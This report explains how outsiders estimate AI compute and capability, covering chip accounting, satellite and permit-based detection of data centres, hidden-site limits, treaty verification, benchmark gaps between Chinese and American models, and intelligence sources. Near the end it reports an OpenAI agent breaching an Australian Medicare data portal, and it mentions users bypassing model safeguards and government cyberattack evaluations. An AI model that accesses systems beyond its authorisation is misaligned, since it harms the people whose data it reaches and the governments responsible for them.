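Outsiders who want to judge a country's or company's progress in AI usually begin with its compute. A developer also needs data and algorithms (the methods a model uses to learn), but only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

### Why compute is the usual proxy

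Developers typically train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, by running many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Very few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A large data centre needs a strong power supply, and because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, it also needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. An observer can look for the chips, the building, the cooling or the electricity, and estimate the compute from any of them.

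Compute is a better proxy for large training runs than for research. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents of compute. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, so an observer has to keep lowering the number of chips it considers worrying.

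### Counting chips

In chip accounting, an observer takes the number of chips that factories have made and subtracts those whose owners they can name. The remainder is the most chips that anyone could be hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

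That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The largest could be much smaller, since a million chips could be split among ten data centres of 100,000 chips each, or a hundred of 10,000. Observers who know who owns the chips also may not know where they are. A company with a million chips may keep them at dozens of sites in several countries.

Smuggling makes the totals for individual countries much less certain. Many of the most powerful chips reach China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence. The low end is close to what indictments and press investigations have documented, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

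Trade records can show how individual chips travel. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. The group also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, these shipments would have contained about 440 chips. That would bring the total C4ADS traced to about 500, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Such records are good evidence of smuggling and its routes, but very poor evidence of its scale.

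Analysts can also estimate a country's compute by working backwards from what the compute is used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces two estimates, one based on every chip China could have obtained and the other on how much compute its companies would need to train their models and serve their users. The second approach, which CIA analysts also used in the missile gap dispute, can pick up compute that the first misses, because a smuggled chip may be missing from trade records but still contributes to the models that Chinese companies release.

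### Epoch AI's search for data centres

Observers look for buildings to find out where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do this using mostly public sources. They usually first hear of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a commercial database or social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they already knew of in Indiana.

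This is cueing, with a news report as the coarse sensor. The researchers also look for cleared land and new roofs in free, low-resolution pictures from the Sentinel-2 satellite, then buy sharper pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They sometimes find sites by chance. While looking for one of Meta's sites in a business park in New Albany, they came across two others, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

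From above, an AI data centre can look much like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers tell them apart by a combination of three features:

- cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row beside it;
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid.

An observer also has to know local building practices. American substations usually stand in the open, but those in China are often inside buildings, with only the cables visible.

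Permits add details that pictures can't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their generators, and the application lists how many there are and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a reasonable first estimate of the site's peak demand. This estimate is becoming less accurate for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup. Permits show only what a company planned, and many local governments, in the United States and elsewhere, do not put them online.

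According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. An observer who notices the cleared land may therefore know a year or more in advance where a great deal of compute will be, but not what its owner will do with it.

Epoch AI's database began with 13 of the largest American sites and has since grown to 96 records. In November 2025 the sites it covered held an estimated 15 per cent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. The share is uncertain partly because Epoch AI also has to estimate the world total, which it does from chip sales.

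The other 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden. The researchers prioritise the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leave out those that opened before 2024. They also acknowledge that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold a significant amount of compute. The coverage figure reflects what one organisation has catalogued so far, and a government that searched every region and bought every picture would presumably find more.

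### From cooling fans to chips

When the researchers have a sharp picture of a site, they count the cooling units and measure their fans. They have worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers themselves. The overhead allows for the heat that lighting and power supplies produce.

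One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document puts the flow of water through the towers at 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry rule, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts,

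which is within 1 per cent of the estimate.

Most estimates are less exact. In principle, a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts. Where the researchers had another estimate of a site's power, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. They expect four out of five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But they had adjusted the model partly to fit the same comparison data, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

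A mistake about the type of cooling can produce a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model cannot handle Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

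The last step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead).

This overhead covers the other parts of the servers and the equipment that connects them. Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for most chips not made by Nvidia. The researchers often do not know which chips a building contains, so they assume a company installs chips about three months after buying them.

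The assumption about which chips a site holds can matter more than the count of fans. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and the overhead is 1.74. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s, the site holds about 57,000 chips, or 144,000 H100-equivalents. If it is full of older chips that draw 700 watts and do the work of one H100 each, the cooling equipment on the roof would look the same, but the site would hold only about 82,000 H100-equivalents.

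Epoch AI compares several sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of the power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a model that also relies on satellite pictures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Professional trackers still disagree about some sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

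### Heat and electricity records

An ordinary photograph shows how much cooling a company has installed, but not whether the computers are running. A thermal camera can help show this because it measures surface temperature. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite pictures, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can show the date a data centre goes live. A seller's claim deserves some caution, but Epoch AI also uses thermal pictures, taken by drones, to tell when a site has started operating. Heat is probably better evidence of activity than of capacity, because a half-empty building gives off much less heat than its cooling equipment could remove.

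Electricity records measure consumption more directly. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about ten megawatts, or one kilowatt each, so an observer can work out roughly how many chips a steady load could supply. A data centre also draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, which helps distinguish it from most commercial buildings, whose use varies greatly over the day. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. A flat load of ten megawatts is therefore a reason to look at a site more closely, but it does not identify the site as an AI data centre.

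Compute per kilowatt also rises as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. For the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that ratio, a ten-megawatt building would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Observers who search for power and cooling will have to find smaller and smaller buildings to track the same amount of compute.

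### What shows at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared data centres of three sizes to find out how small one can be before outsiders can no longer detect it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | What else looks similar or uses power in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size, though many factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads |
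| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of medium-sized commercial buildings |

A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. It needs only about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of ten megawatts of heat. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A building for 1,000 H100-equivalents has no towers, because they are economic only above five to ten megawatts, and a building for 100 has no distinctive features.

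The number of places to check also grows as the facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A government could examine every site in the first group, but if it searched for the smallest facilities, ordinary buildings would produce far more false leads than it could follow up.

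The main test of these thresholds comes from a classifier, a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts and missed all four below, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university's cluster.

Four misses are too few to fix the boundary at ten megawatts, because the limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 megawatts and the smallest site the program found. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. A program that misses a quarter of large data centres would find ten out of ten about once in 18 tries, but would almost never find 100 out of 100. Nor do they report how often the program wrongly identified other buildings as data centres, and a search of a whole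 country would depend heavily on that rate.

They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They think it is enough to show that outsiders can detect data centres of that size, but not to establish the smallest size outsiders could detect. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published.

### How large a hidden site could be

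All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is trying to hide, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They add that nobody has studied deliberate concealment closely and that their range is very uncertain.

Scher and colleagues took a similar view in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They thought that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that the parties to a treaty could locate large data centres within days or weeks. They also reported that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, 10,000 chips for a hidden site would cost about $300 million, and 100,000 would cost about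 $3 billion. A wealthy state could afford either, but an observer might also detect a purchase of that size.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much compute China could divert to a secret project before an agreement with the United States to slow AI development. The estimate is part of a scenario called Plan A and assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. The group was 80 per cent confident that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, which overlaps with Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

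In the scenario itself, the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the world by then has far more compute. According to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, this number does not yet account for the chance of detection. It estimates only the amount of hardware, not how long the project would stay hidden. The group says it remains substantially uncertain and that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

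A very large secret site can still be small compared with open ones. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about half the compute of Google's Omaha site as Epoch AI described it in September 2026. The danger would depend on what the cluster's owner could do with it.

### What a building does not show

Like a fermenter, a data centre can serve many purposes. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one whose owner may use it to experiment on models, to train them or to run them for customers. An observer who measures its power exactly still does not know which of these is happening. A data centre that runs models for customers today could be training a new one next month without looking any different from outside.

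Observers often do not know whose work is being done at a data centre. AI companies rent much of their compute from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

The size of the largest building also does not limit the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than ten kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Developers can also train one model across several distant sites (distributed training). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. They expect developers to use a few large data centres as long as nobody forbids it, but think a state breaking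 an agreement might well spread the work out. Five thousand H100-equivalents draw about five megawatts, less than any site Clymer's program is known to have found.

### What outsiders can do without consent

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, although they recommend some of both. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors could record each one when it leaves the factory and then check that it stays where its owner says it is. The records would still be useful if training moved to many small sites.

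Such tracking needs much more cooperation than taking satellite pictures. Inspectors could begin at once by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave, but the host would have to let them in. A more technical method is to locate each chip roughly by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method reveals less about the site and needs no visits, but manufacturers would have to build it into the chips and protect each chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

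Even the search for hidden buildings often depends on someone else's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can use satellites without asking anyone. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but require access to the airspace, and getting electricity records requires the power company's help. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country's own authorities would work with international inspectors to locate its smaller data centres.

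Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), think satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, could help find hidden data centres, as could news reports and social media posts. They expect these methods to work best combined with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors can use an image to decide where to visit, then check on site what it doesn't show. Suppliers' records might help too, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. If a developer split its work among small clusters, Baker and colleagues would rely more on whistleblowers and on an unbroken record of who has held each chip.

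In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence operations can show the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in compute and power supply. But one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another's computers are doing, so outside observation is of limited use for checking rules about training. The report deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that rules will therefore have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

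Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification when states consent to it. In one of their schemes, states would install special hardware in data centres to check what the chips are doing, and set up another data centre, trusted by both sides, to process the results without exposing secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible with enough political will and some participation by the countries being watched, but warn that most of the methods they studied need years of research first.

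Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about undeclared sites. At a supervised data centre, inspectors can check the chips one by one and, as a last resort, have the power cut off. If outsiders cannot find hidden sites, inspectors see only the compute that a state has chosen to show them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that how much intrusion a state will accept depends partly on how tense its relations with the other side are and how much it fears advanced AI.

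## Watching AI development: models, people and inside sources

An outsider who knows how many chips a developer has must still guess how good its models are. Once the developer releases a model, anyone can test its capabilities directly. But developers also use models they have not released, and outsiders can learn about those only from published results, insiders or spying.

### Testing a released model

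Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs secret and sell access online. A tester who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, so the developer never sees the questions. The tester can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what it can do without them. Weights also reveal a model's size, which helps analysts estimate how much compute went into training it. Epoch AI describes its compute estimates for several DeepSeek models as confident and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculative, and lists the compute behind most of Anthropic's and Google's models as unknown.

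The usual test of a model's abilities is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. If the questions are public, a good score may mean only that the model saw them during training. A poor score may mean that the tester gave the model too little time or unsuitable tools, so it does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the result. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The table gives four of the nine results, with two American models for comparison.

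| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly secret | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming) | Secret | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on these two public tests but more than 30 points behind on the secret ones. DeepSeek may have trained the model on the public questions, knowingly or not. The public tests may also have become too easy to show differences between the best models, and the secret ones may require skills in which DeepSeek's model is weaker. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

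To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from the study of school examinations, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent of the time.

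CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model performing level with American models that were only two months old. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, because CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing while independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies better to the trend than to the eight-month estimate, which is close to what independent analysts have found.

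### The alarm over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. American leaders had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this gap might have closed.

A week later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks. In the first, the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in software that Chrome uses to run web pages. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the second, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack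 on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended company if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, presumably with the companies' help. A foreign government testing the same models through the public service would face those safeguards and might mistake a model's refusal for a lack of ability.

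By mid-September, newer models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Axios was right that the model was close to the leaders in July, but the ranking covered only a few weeks, and an average over many tests was weak evidence of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks.

### How far behind China is

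Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach the level of earlier American ones. It found that since 2023 they had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Analysts were still using this figure in the autumn of 2026. Other recent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Barry made this comparison for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives its gap in points rather than months.

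| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 12 points |

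In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also estimated that China's open-weight models were about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

A gap in points can look tiny while the gap in time is large. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). To turn points into months, an analyst has to know how fast the leaders are improving:

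gap in months = gap in points / points gained per month.

In Epoch AI's comparison, open-weight models were eight points, or four months, behind the leading models, so the leaders were gaining about two points a month. If the leaders began to gain four points a month, the same eight-point gap would equal two months, although open-weight models would be no closer in ability.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Qwen3-Max, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, 145.3 points, with a confidence range from 139.8 to 153.2. That range covers almost a year of American progress, since the bottom is below the score of an OpenAI model from January 2025 and the top is above the score of one from December 2025.

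The choice of tests can affect the measured gap between models as much as the models themselves do. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, so that 60 per cent of it used private questions or answers, the gap between closed and open-weight models grew from three points to 12. The firm also replaced several tests with different ones, so secrecy may explain only part of the change. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a later article in Tom's Hardware, gave scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. It suggests that tighter American controls could leave China as much as nine months behind. That may prove right, but the gap always jumps when one side releases a new model, so a single jump doesn't establish a trend.

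### Homegrown and borrowed ability

A benchmark measures how well a Chinese model performs, but not how much of that performance depends on American work. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models this way. Several leading Chinese developers deny it.

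ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. On past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. This would explain the measured gap well, but there is little evidence on how much distillation helps.

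The distinction matters for predicting what China could do alone. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the United States should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from, so they might slow down too. Two countries could both be seven months behind on every benchmark, yet one might stall as soon as the leader stopped releasing models.

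### Models that nobody outside can test

The gaps in the table are between released models, but the companies' own staff use newer ones. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimates that in early 2026 the best of these were about two months ahead of any the public could use. The institute campaigns for tighter controls on AI companies and does not explain how it reached the figure. A delay of that length is plausible, though, since OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

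Such delays distort the measured gap between countries. If American developers hold a finished model for *a* months before releasing it and Chinese developers hold theirs for *c* months, then

true gap = gap between releases + *a* − *c*.

ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap, because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. That makes *a* two months and *c* about zero. But *c* is a guess, because outsiders cannot see inside the Chinese companies. If one of them had secretly held a model for six months, the true gap would be three months instead of nine.

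Developers sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing what it has done. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Outsiders could then be sure that OpenAI had a model capable of original mathematics of this quality, but they could not tell how long OpenAI had had it, how many other problems it had failed to solve, or how good it was at anything besides mathematics.

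OpenAI also chose to announce the result. Companies that compete for customers and investors have reason to publicise their results, so their silence is weak evidence that they have none. The silence of a secret government laboratory would be even weaker evidence. But some companies show nothing for years. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute writes that even the US government cannot see its work.

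The delay matters more as companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff each produced eight times as much code as before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of it. A rival that judged the company's progress only by its released models would be studying models that had already helped to build their successors.

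### Access before release in the United States

The US government can ask its own companies for access to their models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of powerful new models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The NSA and other agencies are to use secret benchmarks to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify.

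Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two strongest public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Officials had learned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The department eased the restrictions on 26 June and lifted those on Fable 5 on 30 June. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

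The America First Policy Institute argues that neither measure covers models that companies use only internally. The order covers models that a developer plans to release. It also provides for talks on whether a model still in development should qualify, but does not make clear whether officials may then test it. The June restrictions covered only two named models, and some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a stronger one later that month.

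The institute proposes three remedies. The agencies could interpret the existing voluntary arrangement as covering internal models, the president could make access compulsory, or companies could report regularly on what their best internal models can do. In each case, the duty would begin when a model at any stage of development matched or beat the company's previous best on the secret benchmarks.

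The institute is right about the gap, but its trigger would be awkward to apply. Developers improve their models continually, so a company might pass its previous best every few weeks, and officials would need enough staff to keep up. The government would still depend on the company to run the benchmarks honestly and report the results, unless it placed its own people inside the company.

Nobody outside the government can judge how well the present arrangement works. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Foreign governments have no such arrangement, and may find out very late what an American model has done, even on their own territory.

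In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least two months, twice as long as the American testing period. If the agent had done lasting damage, the government would have lost much of its time to respond before it learned of the breach.

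### Staff, spies and hackers

People who work at a developer know about its unreleased models, and an outsider can learn something from what they publish and where they work. Chinese developers often publish technical reports with their models, and DeepSeek's report on V4 gave CAISI claims to check. American companies publish less about how they build theirs. A company that stops publishing may only be protecting its business, unlike the physicists who stopped publishing on fission in the 1940s.

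Hiring shows where a developer is putting its effort, and the movement of researchers shows where knowledge may travel. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. Few return to China, though those who do, such as the founder of Moonshot AI, attract a lot of attention.

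People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. The America First Policy Institute claims that perhaps as many as half of the researchers at the top American AI companies are "unvetted Chinese nationals". It offers this as an upper limit, and the true share is probably lower, since Qian's figure of 35.7 per cent includes people who have become American citizens. A large foreign workforce gives Chinese intelligence more people to approach or put pressure on, for example through relatives at home, but neither figure shows how many have agreed to help.

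American intelligence has fewer people to approach at Chinese AI developers than Chinese intelligence has at American ones. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and Chinese developers find it hard to attract researchers from the United States. One well-placed source at such a small company could know nearly everything, but would also be easier to catch.

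Whistleblowers come forward on their own, so a government cannot count on them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns in public. A Chinese employee would risk much more than a lawsuit by telling a foreigner about a secret project.

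Little reliable evidence about recruited sources is public. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* relays a New York Times report that American officials believe China recruited a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive to gather information and perhaps to press for sales of the company's best chips. The public has not seen the evidence. If the officials are right, China wanted to learn about the supply of chips as well as the models, and perhaps to influence that supply.

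Hackers can read a company's internal messages. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The intruder did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had carelessly left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of records, including users' chats and secret keys. An intruder who gets further into a company's systems can copy a model's weights, and so steal the model as well as spy on it.

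Distillation exposes the company that does it, because the owner of the copied model can see the questions. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese developers had sent its models about 16 million questions and tasks. MiniMax sent about 13 million of these, mostly about writing software. In September Anthropic reported 151 million more from Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic learned which skills the two companies most wanted to improve without having a source inside either.

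### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which was better at reasoning, on 20 January 2025. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million, a small fraction of what American developers were spending. (The figure covered only the final training run of V3, not the research or the chips.)

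*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the signs had been public. Chinese newspapers had profiled DeepSeek since 2023, describing its ambition to build AI as capable as a human and even reporting the size of its new office, 1,950 square metres. Hangzhou, where the company is based, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards the cost of compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's models several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot in the autumn of 2024.

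Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised. The intelligence agencies may have known more than they said, since most of their work is secret. The article infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to explain what DeepSeek's work meant for the United States.

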